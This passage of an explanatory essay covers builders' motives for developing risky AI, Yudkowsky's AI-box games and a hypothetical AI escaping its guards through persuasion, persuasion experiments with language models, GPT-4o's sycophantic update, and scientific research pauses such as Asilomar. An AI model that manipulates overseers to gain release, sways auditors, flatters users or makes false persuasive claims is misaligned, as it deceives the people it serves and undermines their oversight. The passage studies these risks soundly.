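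Nobody has run a comparable test on employees of the frontier AI companies, so any claim that their reasoning is motivated is an inference. Marks's posts offer some evidence against the simplest form of that claim. He said that more senior employees were more concerned, although senior staff usually have the most money at stake. But motivated reasoning could affect their opinion of competitors instead of the danger. An employee can admit that AI may kill everyone and still feel comfortable at work by believing that a rival would be worse. Coxon told Axios that he had sometimes seen what might be excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead.

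The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term "moral disengagement" for the ways people switch off their own moral standards. They may give harmful work a noble purpose, describe it in mild language, compare it with something worse, shift responsibility to others, play down the consequences, or blame or dehumanise the victims. For *The Role of Moral Disengagement in the Execution Process* (2005), Osofsky, Bandura and Zimbardo questioned staff at three prisons in the southern United States. Disengagement was highest among those who carried out executions and lowest among those who comforted the families. This does not prove that disengagement made the executions possible, since the job may have attracted people who already thought that way.

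This too is inferred from what AI workers say. Saying "our competitors are less responsible" compares the work with something worse, and saying "it's happening anyway" shifts responsibility. But Hubinger and Marks emphasize the consequences rather than playing them down. Bandura's theory is also hard to apply here because a true justification can sound exactly like an excuse. For example, an employee who says a rival would cause a worse disaster may be right.

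Diffusion of responsibility means each person feels less obliged to act when others could act too. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Darley and Latané had students hear, over an intercom, what seemed to be someone having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. Later experiments found a weaker effect when the emergency was clearly dangerous.

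Whether this happens among AI workers is again a guess, but they can leave responsibility to many other people. An engineer can leave safety to the safety team, the safety team can leave the decision to build to the executives, and the executives can say that only governments can stop a race. But in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 outside specialists gave the greatest responsibility for dealing with AI risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments and other rule-makers. They rated users and the public as most vulnerable to those risks.

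Pay and prestige are easier to observe. In September 2026 Anthropic was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was aiming for more than $1 trillion. Many employees therefore had fortunes at stake. Money can also discourage criticism after people leave. When Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the threat to take back shares after journalists reported it. His case and Coxon's show that some people will give up a great deal of money, but we don't know how many stay for it. It would help to know whether employees' estimates of the danger change when their shares gain value.

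Prestige is harder to separate from interest in the work. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. He told *The New York Times* that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he had not. The excuse was probably accurate in his case, but he did not seem to take much comfort in it.

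### People who think the risk is worth taking

Many builders may simply have weighed the benefits against the danger and decided to go ahead, though the explanations above assume they need help to overlook it. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei imagined AI achieving a century of progress in biology and medicine within a decade. In the Cybernews poll, 48.5% of researchers expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be fairly or very good, and 29% expected it to be bad. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind estimates the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he considers absurdly high. He says he would leave if he did not think his work directly reduced the risk.

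A person can coherently accept a 10% chance of disaster. For someone who expects to live another 40 years, AI with a 10% chance of killing them immediately would still raise their life expectancy if it otherwise added more than about four and a half years to their life. Someone with a serious illness may have even more to gain.

The calculation assumes that the alternative is no AI at all, when a slower and safer programme might bring most of the same benefits. It also leaves out future generations and people who would refuse the gamble. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Builders who go ahead are taking the risk on behalf of people who have not agreed to it, even if the public is badly informed.

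### People who would welcome a successor

A few people would not regard AI replacing humanity as a loss. The roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants in *Mind Children* (1988). Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the trial-and-error training that many AI systems use, argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for succession by AI instead of resisting it. Parents usually expect their children to outlive them and do not consider this a harm. Someone who thinks advanced AI will have richer lives than ours may likewise see human extinction as a sad but acceptable part of progress. Critics can object that children do not usually kill their parents, and that nobody knows whether AI systems would experience anything.

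It is unclear how many builders would welcome AI replacing humanity. Surveys that measure only how likely people think this is cannot identify them, because someone who gives a high probability may welcome the outcome or fear it. More evidence of danger would not change these builders' minds, and an agreement among companies to avoid human extinction would have little appeal to them.

An argument at a party between Elon Musk and Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, may have influenced the whole AI industry. The physicist Max Tegmark recalls in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Page called digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and accused Musk of being "speciesist" for favouring humans. Musk has often told the story to explain why he did not want Google to build AGI first.

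## Whether AI systems can persuade people to act against their interests

Altman, Musk and Page argued about whether to build advanced AI, and an AI system could join such arguments. By 2026 researchers had tested language models against paid volunteers, professional canvassers and champion debaters, and the newest models were more persuasive than all of them. But the experiments measured effects on opinions, quiz answers, petition signatures and small donations. The idea that an AI could talk people into building something dangerous comes mostly from thought experiments.

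### The AI-box games

One early proposal for handling an advanced AI was to seal it in a computer that could only exchange text with its makers, who would release it once they were convinced it was safe. Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, objected that an AI smarter than any person would talk its makers into letting it out. When people told him they could always say no, he offered to play the AI in a private text chat while they played the gatekeeper. If the gatekeeper still refused after at least two hours, Yudkowsky would pay a small sum.

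Eliezer Yudkowsky played the part of an AI trying to persuade a human gatekeeper to release it. He played against Nathan Russell for $10 in March 2002 and David McFadzean for $20 that July. He evidently won, since he told readers he would not explain how he did it. *AI-Box Experiment*, a short online account, lists five games, of which the AI player won three and the gatekeeper two.

After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote down the rules. The AI player could not offer real money or make real threats, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words that would release the AI did not count. The gatekeeper could refuse for any reason or none, but had to keep talking. Both players had to keep the conversation secret. Yudkowsky wanted secrecy because he thought people who read a transcript would say they would never have fallen for that. The secrecy also prevents anyone from finding out whether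 the gatekeepers gave in to a good argument or just thought it would make a better story.

The games are evidence against the claim that a person who has firmly decided to refuse will always manage to. They cannot show how often people would give in, because there were few games and the players volunteered. The gatekeepers also knew that nothing would escape if they lost. Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

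Yudkowsky's rules also left out most of what protects an institution. A single gatekeeper had to decide alone, without consulting friends or a committee. Yudkowsky suggested a version with several gatekeepers but said he had no time to run it. In *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating*, a later player describes losing as the AI to a gatekeeper who behaved like a bureaucracy, announcing that a test was illegal or that a colleague had to approve it. The AI stayed in its box, but over two hours and twenty minutes the gatekeeper gave it the medical databases of 500 hospitals and live video from people's phones, and allowed the release of nanobots (microscopic robots).

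The gatekeeper had won under Yudkowsky's rules, because even accepting the plans for a dangerous device does not count as letting the AI out. But if the worry is that people will build something harmful, accepting the plans may be the most important step.

### A message from space

*Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* (Hippke and Learned, 2018) describes a hypothetical AI that could reach humanity only by persuasion. The AI arrives as a radio message from another civilisation, so it can do nothing until people build a machine to run it.

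1. The message says that its senders are friendly and that it contains a library in the form of an AI, with instructions for running it.
2. A government builds an isolated computer on the Moon, with fusion bombs ready to destroy it.
3. The AI offers a cure for cancer and asks for 10% more computing power in return.
4. The cure turns out to be a set of blueprints for nanobots that nobody understands.
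5. Someone eventually releases the AI. It might be a guard whose daughter is dying, or a government under pressure from a public that has heard about the cure.

People in the story don't have to be stupid to grant the AI's requests. Each request is small compared with what the AI offers, and they have already accepted a similar bargain.

Hippke and Learned argue that if an isolated AI has some chance of escaping in every period, it will eventually escape. This is correct if the chance stays the same. At 1% a year, the chance of an escape within a century is about 63%. But if the chance starts at 1% and halves each year as the guards learn, the chance that the AI ever escapes stays below 2%. The guards could also switch the AI off. The argument is a good reason not to rely on isolation forever, but it doesn't show that an escape would be likely in any particular decade.

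The story also assumes that a sufficiently intelligent AI could persuade or trick its guards, which is the point most in doubt. Although they describe how the message might end humanity, Hippke and Learned strongly encourage people to read it, because they think the risk is very small and the possible benefit very large. Many builders of AI have made a similar judgement about their own work.

### What makes a language model persuasive

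Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, and researchers can measure how persuasive these systems are. In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talk with an AI that tries to persuade them, and rate it again. A control group talks about something unrelated or doesn't have a conversation. If the first group ends up an average of 10 points closer to the AI's position than the control group, the effect is 10 percentage points.

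*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, reports the largest set of experiments of this kind. It collected 76,977 responses from British adults, who discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models for an average of nine minutes. The most persuasive ordinary model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved opinions by almost 12 points. Conversations were more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, by 41% in one experiment and 52% in another. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

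The researchers compared several things that might make a model more persuasive.

| Change | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | about 1.6 points more |
| Newer version of GPT-4o, of about the same size | 3.5 points more |
| Extra training for persuasion, in freely available models | 2.3 points more |
| Information about the listener | about 0.4 points more |
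| Instructions to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 points more |

Tailoring arguments to each listener made little difference in this study, although many people had feared that AI would persuade that way. The number of factual claims a model made predicted its persuasiveness much better. Extra training made one small model, cheap enough for almost anyone to run, as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o. Companies that limit their own models therefore cannot prevent other people from making persuasive ones.

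The models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. The researchers checked 466,769 claims, mostly with another AI model, and found that 81% were accurate. But when the March version of GPT-4o was instructed to rely on facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that a system combining the most effective features would move opinions by 15.9 points and that about 30% of its claims would be wrong.

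The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. A model that produces claims very quickly may make more mistakes. If so, a company that trains a model to persuade could make it less truthful without anyone intending that.

### Against human persuaders

A model that moves opinions by 12 points is more worrying if people cannot do the same. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate American social and political questions for ten minutes against either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had those facts, it was more persuasive than human opponents in 64% of the comparisons that were not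 ties. Without them, it was not clearly more persuasive than people, and having the facts did not make human opponents more persuasive.

This finding appears to conflict with the small effect of personal information in the *Science* experiments. One possible reason is that GPT-4 had instructions to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it could not present many facts and may have gained more from choosing them well. But the estimate is very uncertain, and the effect was not statistically clear on the topics where opinions were strongest. The researchers measured opinions only immediately after the debate.

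A quiz with cash prizes is a better test of whether people will act against their own interests than their opinions about school uniforms or taxes. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes such a quiz, with 1,242 people taking part as quiz takers or persuaders. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer they recommended. Some quiz takers had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as their persuader instead of a person. Each persuader argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others, chosen at random.

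| Quiz takers' situation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Alone | 70% |
| Claude argues for the right answer | 82% |
| A person argues for the right answer | 78% |
| Claude argues for the wrong answer | 55% |
| A person argues for the wrong answer | 62% |

When Claude argued for wrong answers, it cost quiz takers more money than human persuaders did. The sums were small, and the quiz takers knew the advice might be unhelpful. In a second experiment, the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 was about as persuasive as people overall but better at arguing for wrong answers.

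By the end of 2025 the evidence was mixed. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined the available comparisons and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between models and people. The results varied with the model, the topic and the form of the conversation, so some models could still have been much more persuasive than people and others less.

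*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models against stronger human opponents and reported a clearer result. It covered four experiments with 6,923 listeners and 18,978 conversations. Three of the experiments concerned ten British policy questions, and the conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included four world debating champions. The debaters chose the questions, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

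| Human persuaders | Effect on opinions | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary volunteers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Canvassers from a fundraising firm | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Forty-three of the debaters then spent two four-hour sessions studying the AI that had beaten them. They improved slightly, but the AI still led by 4.1 points. The lead disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters did. It normally wrote 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. The limits reduced the number of factual claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to about 12.

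The AI was more persuasive than the human persuaders largely because it said more, at least in text. The software stopped the humans from pasting in prepared material, so they may have been slower than they would be in real life. Whether the people being persuaded thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

The effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

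### From opinions to actions

People often change their minds without changing what they do. In the last of the 2026 experiments with experts, the AI and professional canvassers each tried to get people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity in earlier years, increased the average donation by about 7 pence. The AI increased it by 21 pence. Four and a half months later, when people received another £1 and could donate again, neither attempt still had a detectable effect.

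In a larger study, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues recruited 14,779 British adults, who talked with a model for about seven minutes about one of eight real petitions. To sign, they had to go to another website and enter their names and email addresses. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

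The conversations that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Instructing the AI to provide information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions and the worst ways to get people to sign, though it still raised signatures by 16 points. Opinions moved most among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose most among people who already had. An AI can therefore get people to act without changing their minds, by prompting them to do something they already favoured.

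An AI would struggle to persuade a company to build a dangerous technology it opposed. It might much more easily persuade a company that already wanted to build the technology but was hesitating over safety. This persuasion would also be harder to recognise, because the company's managers could truthfully say that they had always wanted to go ahead.

But people lose little by signing a petition or giving a few pence to a children's charity, and they may be glad they did. Of these experiments, only the quiz clearly tested whether an AI could get people to do something that left them worse off.

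### GPT-4o and its users

One AI model affected its developer's decisions, though perhaps without persuading anyone. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. AI researchers call this sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and finished about a day later.

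Companies train such models partly by scoring their replies and making high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes weakened the main score, which had limited flattery. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. The company had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk. Users in a small trial liked the new version, so OpenAI released it, a decision it later called "the wrong call". User approval had misled OpenAI both in training the model and in deciding whether to release it.

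In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, and the company restored the model for paying subscribers. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that some of them had become attached to it. OpenAI (2026) gave more practical reasons, saying that subscribers wanted time to move their creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It said their feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

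OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, except for some business customers, who kept it until 3 April. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. If that is a percentage of all ChatGPT users, the total includes the many people without a subscription, who could not have chosen GPT-4o. With 500 million users, 0.1% would be half a million people.

To show that GPT-4o persuaded users to defend it, someone would need conversations in which it argued for its own survival, and some reason to think those users would not have protested anyway. OpenAI's published material fits a simpler explanation.

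1. Users reward the replies that please them.
2. OpenAI trains the model on those rewards, and it becomes more pleasing.
3. Some users become attached to it.
4. OpenAI removes the model and the attached users complain.
5. OpenAI restores it and makes later models warmer.

This can happen without the model having a goal of its own or anyone believing anything false. The argument is weakest between the second step and the third. The flattering April update lasted only a few days, so the users who protested in August had become attached to other versions. OpenAI had used thumbs-up ratings to train those versions too, but people can also grow fond of a tool because it is familiar, and nobody has measured how much of the attachment came from the training.

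It is also doubtful that OpenAI acted against its interests. Bringing back a product that paying customers want is ordinary business, and the company retired the model six months later anyway. The users' interests are harder to judge. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the April update responded to a *New York Times* article about people whom a chatbot's answers had sent "spiraling", but others may have enjoyed GPT-4o without harm.

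The episode would matter more if the model had been dangerous. A company that needed to withdraw a dangerous model quickly might face many customers who depended on it and did not believe the warning. Ethyl had a similar reason to keep selling leaded petrol, its main business, but drivers did not grow fond of the fuel as users can of a model.

### From a changed opinion to a built machine

A 12-point effect in a survey is an average over people who have nothing to lose by changing their answers, and some of them change their minds completely. In the 2026 experiments with experts, 48% of the people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% of those who had talked to a person. But the participants had no budget to spend and no colleagues to convince, and researchers paid them to take part. Experiments on voters have a similar weakness. Nature Asia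 (2025) notes that participants in one such study knew the AI would try to persuade them, so real campaigns might turn out differently.

Institutions usually build things only after several people have agreed, often over months and against opposition. This protects against weak persuaders, provided that those people think independently. Suppose a committee of five decides by majority, and an AI has a 20% chance of persuading each member independently. It then has only about a 6% chance of winning the vote. If all five rely on the same briefing and accept or reject it together, the chance goes back up to 20%. If the AI instead has a 60% chance with each member independently, its chance of winning the vote is 68%, so the committee is slightly easier to persuade than a single member would be.

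Evidence on repeated contact, trusted advisers, and AI-written research and policy advice would better show whether an AI could influence a decision to build something.

The experiments on opinions mostly tested single conversations, but an employee may consult the same system every day. Repetition might keep an effect from fading, add to it, or teach people to resist. In the quiz, Claude began about 13 points ahead of human persuaders and lost about a point of that lead with each question, mostly when it argued for wrong answers. After quiz takers had seen through one of these attempts, they followed Claude's advice 60% of the time instead of 73%, but they showed no such distrust of human persuaders.

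This is encouraging, but Claude was an unusually bad adviser, since it argued for the wrong answer about half the time. People would have few chances to notice if an adviser misled them only once in 100 answers. The quiz also had only ten questions. Hackenburg and colleagues recommend testing whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen the effects, because the effects of daily use can't be predicted from a decline from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a single conversation.

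Trust may matter as much as repetition. The persuaders in these experiments were strangers to their listeners, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. Friends and doctors can sometimes persuade people when a stranger would fail. AI systems may already have some of this advantage, since OpenAI said in 2025 that many people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. But people who ask for advice may not follow it, especially when it would require a large sacrifice. An experiment could test the effect of trust by having people work with an AI for several months, then comparing how they respond to the same bad recommendation from that AI, an unfamiliar AI and a human colleague.

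An AI could influence an institution through research and policy advice, without trying to persuade its members in conversation. An AI that helps write a risk assessment can affect which dangers the assessment covers, which studies it cites and how certain it sounds. The AI might overstate a rival's progress and so convince a government that it is trapped in a race. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the related danger that a misaligned AI might influence its auditors' judgement.

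None of the persuasion experiments described here tested this. Participants failed to spot false claims, which is a bad sign, but they had only minutes to read and were not specialists. Officials can check sources and ask for a second opinion, though that opinion may come from the same model. Robert Kehoe's near-monopoly on American lead research shows how much a supplier of research can influence officials who have little else to read.

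Researchers could test the danger by giving groups of experienced officials a realistic decision and a set of briefings. Some groups would get briefings from an AI instructed to favour one option, and others would get neutral ones. Half of the groups in each condition would also have an independent critic. The researchers would measure what each group decided, including how much money it committed and what safety conditions it attached.

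## Biologists who stopped their own research

In July 1974 eleven American scientists asked biologists everywhere to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different sources, often different species. The eleven, who included two of the technique's inventors, called for a halt because they saw a danger, whereas the physicists who built the hydrogen bomb and the founders of the AI companies saw a danger and went ahead. As far as anyone knows, university biologists complied for seven months, until scientists meeting at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, agreed on safety rules.

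The biologists' decision to stop their own research had hardly any precedent. Time's *DOOMSDAY* cited only one, from 1939, when a few physicists asked their colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that Germany might use. Those physicists wanted secrecy and continued their research.

### Holding back alone

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to join bacterial genes to a monkey virus that caused tumours in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz hoped to copy the virus's genes inside *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. When she described the plan at a summer course, her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Nobody knew whether the virus could cause cancer in people, and Pollack feared that the bacteria might spread it. Berg saw no real danger at first, but he postponed the experiment after consulting colleagues. Mertz later found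 a much easier way to join DNA. She used it to make the combined molecules, then destroyed them instead of putting them into bacteria.

This restraint was unilateral, and it put Berg's group at a disadvantage. Stanley Cohen, who worked down the hall from Berg, and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, used the easier method on DNA that had nothing to do with tumour viruses. In 1973 they became the first to copy recombinant DNA in bacteria. Yi (2025) points out in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that the halt in Berg's laboratory had given them the opportunity. The replaceability argument was half right here, because others did get the credit and later the patents, but with a safer experiment than the one Berg had dropped.

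Boyer described the results at a conference in June 1973. Some of the younger scientists there were alarmed, and the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The Academy put Berg in charge.

### The letter of July 1974

Berg's committee met for one day in April 1974. Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) reports that Berg remembered the biologist Norton Zinder saying that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments. Their letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), appeared in *Science* on 26 July and made four recommendations.

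1. Scientists everywhere should put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria or in other viruses.
2. They should think carefully before linking other animal DNA to bacterial DNA.
3. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, should set up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines.
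4. Scientists from all over the world should meet early in 1975 to decide what to do next.

The committee admitted that it was worried about a potential risk and had very little evidence of an actual one. It also accepted that some worthwhile experiments would have to wait.

Many biologists disliked the letter. Ephraim Anderson, who studied gut infections in London, called it pompous, partly because a word missing from one printed version made it seem to ban his long-running research. But Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama promised to stop experiments already under way and sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum asking for tighter limits.

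Berg later wrote that everyone observed the moratorium, and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports the same. Nobody inspected the laboratories, so the evidence is only that no breach has come to light. The claim is still fairly believable for university science, because biologists get credit for a discovery by publishing it first, and publishing an experiment covered by the moratorium would have revealed the breach.

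### Four days at Asilomar

About 150 scientists from 13 countries met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975, along with several lawyers and 16 journalists, who had agreed to file no stories until the meeting ended. The experiments that would measure the danger were among those the scientists had stopped. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, led a session on getting around this problem by using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape would matter much less.

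On the third evening the lawyers explained how an injured employee might sue, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might gain authority over the research. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to agree among themselves. Berg's organising committee sat up that night writing a statement, and the participants had until noon to accept it. They voted overwhelmingly for Brenner's wording: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over."

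Four or five people opposed the final statement. Two of them, Cohen and James Watson, had signed the letter that began the pause. Cohen refused to support wording he had not seen, while Watson wanted the work to restart without such detailed restrictions.

The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sorted experiments into four levels of risk and matched each with a level of containment. The rules were to be strict at first and to loosen as knowledge improved. A few kinds of experiments stayed on hold, including those with DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

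An NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules the next day. The full guidelines followed in July 1976, and for some riskier experiments they required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The NIH did not relax the rules substantially until the end of 1978. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that by 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated, and some were part of the curriculum in good high schools.

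*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) reports that scientists had by then done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented harm to public health. We therefore can't learn from the pause whether stopping research prevents disasters, because there was probably no disaster to prevent. The pause is much better evidence that ambitious scientists in a competitive field can all stop at once over a danger nobody has demonstrated.

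### Why the pause held

Each scientist lost very little by stopping. The letter covered two types of experiment, so they had plenty of other work to do. With a meeting promised within months, they risked only a short delay, and their competitors were waiting too. Berg had no such assurance in 1971. In the terms of the two-firm table, mutual restraint was nearly as good for each scientist as racing, and anyone who cheated was likely to be found out.

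The field was also small. Its members met at the same conferences and depended on one another for materials, such as the enzyme that Boyer's laboratory supplied for cutting DNA. Any accident would probably have affected them and their staff first. When Berg had his laboratory workers' blood tested in 1973, all of them had antibodies to the monkey virus, though some may have got them from early batches of polio vaccine that contained the virus.

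Fear of outside control also helped. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers at Asilomar, told Michigan Public (2025) that the lawyers had warned the scientists that less sympathetic people would step in if the scientists did not take the lead. Berg said in 2004 that the participants did not want to leave the rules to others.

The NIH paid for the great majority of this research. Scientists relied on goodwill alone for seven months, but after that the NIH could withhold money from any laboratory that ignored its guidelines. People who cite the case as a triumph of self-regulation can easily overlook this.

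### When the money arrived

There was little money in recombinant DNA in July 1974, but this was already changing. That November, during the pause, Stanford filed for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's methods. Berg knew about the filing and worried that publicity would derail the discussion of safety. In April 1976 Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson founded Genentech to make medicines with the technique.

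Several groups were soon racing to make insulin in bacteria. Early in 1977 a researcher in San Francisco used biological material that the NIH had not yet certified, apparently by mistake. The laboratory learned of the breach on 4 February but kept working with the resulting bacteria for about another month before destroying them. The breach became public through rumours and a reporter's telephone call. Yi quotes an observer in Boyer's laboratory at the time who found that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

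Genentech worked faster by building an artificial insulin gene, because the strictest rules applied to natural human genes and not to artificial ones. The NIH guidelines did not bind privately funded work in any case. Replacing a natural gene with a known artificial one also removed much of the original worry, so the rules may have pushed the company towards a safer method.

*Asilomar Goes Underground* reports that biotechnology firms around Boston welcomed local laws on recombinant DNA because they and their investors wanted predictable rules, while university scientists resented interference by town officials. These local laws contradict the National Library of Medicine's statement that none of the federal, state or local controls proposed in the 1970s became law, although Congress did not pass any.

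### What the scientists left out

Berg chose the participants at Asilomar, nearly all of them molecular biologists. David Baltimore, who opened the meeting, ruled out discussion of human genetic engineering and biological weapons. The activist group Science for the People sent an open letter saying that biologists could not regulate the field wisely by themselves and that the public should take part. The participants received copies of the letter but never formally discussed it.

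Berg and Singer defended the meeting's narrow agenda in 1995, saying that the organisers had little time and that applications such as human genetic engineering were too speculative to discuss. This is a reasonable defence for leaving out human genetic engineering, but weapons were a more immediate problem. One of the meeting's own working groups thought military use might be the greatest hazard and wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against it. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, says the organisers left this out on the grounds that the participants were divided. A Soviet delegate told the closing session that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community, although the Soviet Union had by then secretly begun using recombinant DNA in its germ-weapons programme.

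A stronger statement at Asilomar would probably not have stopped the Soviet programme, which went on to violate even the Biological Weapons Convention. But the programme's existence means that the claim of universal compliance covers only science done in the open. The people with the most dangerous intentions were outside the agreement, and the conference did not address them.

Some critics think the scientists were mainly protecting themselves from regulation. The historian Susan Wright, quoted in Biosafety Now's *spineless again*, says the conference was designed to support an earlier decision to have the NIH develop voluntary controls. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that the conference's main legacy is the model of scientists governing themselves, more than any rule they wrote. The organisers can reasonably reply that their rules were strict and delayed their own work.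 They may have taken the danger seriously and also wanted to decide how to handle it themselves.

Asilomar did not prevent a public argument. Hearings, lawsuits and protests went on for about five years afterwards, and Berg told a senator that the whole exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous", according to Distillations.

### Bird flu, 2012

In 2011 researchers at two laboratories, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They hoped to learn whether H5N1 could start a pandemic, but critics feared that the altered virus might escape and cause one. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including the heads of both laboratories, announced a 60-day pause on such experiments.

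The pause lasted a year. In January 2013 the researchers ended it in countries that had decided on safety rules, and the work resumed. Like the pause of 1974, it was short and involved a small, publicly funded field. But this time the researchers stopped only after they had made the viruses, and both laboratories published their results during the pause. The argument about safety continued, and in October 2014 the American government stopped funding some experiments of this type. It lifted the halt in December 2017, when it introduced a new system of review.

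### Gene-edited babies, 2018

By 2015 a technique called CRISPR had made it much easier to alter genes. Altering an embryo's genes is especially contentious because the child can pass the changes on. Berg and Baltimore were among the scientists who publicly urged caution that year. An international meeting chaired by Baltimore concluded that it would be irresponsible to create babies with altered genes until the method was safe and society broadly agreed. *Trust in Science* compared this with the 1970s, when informal talks had also led to a published appeal and then a conference.

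In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to protect them from HIV. A third gene-edited child was born later. He Jiankui had told several American scientists about his plans, and none of them made the plans public. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

The norm failed even though nearly every scientist in the field had respected it. A fertility clinic has most of the necessary equipment, and Chinese investigators said that He Jiankui had raised his own money and evaded supervision, so no funder could stop him. When one determined person can do something irreversible, a norm against it fails the first time anyone breaks it. A breach or two of the 1974 pause, by contrast, could have done little harm if the experiments were as harmless as they now seem.

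### Mirror life

Many of life's molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of hands. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and their DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems and the viruses that normally kill bacteria recognise molecules by their shape, so they might fail to stop it.

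In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create a mirror organism without convincing evidence that it would be safe. They published a 299-page technical report alongside the warning. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several of them had once regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal but changed their minds after analysing the risks. The lead author, Kate Adamala, had been one of four principal investigators on an American government grant for research towards a mirror cell.

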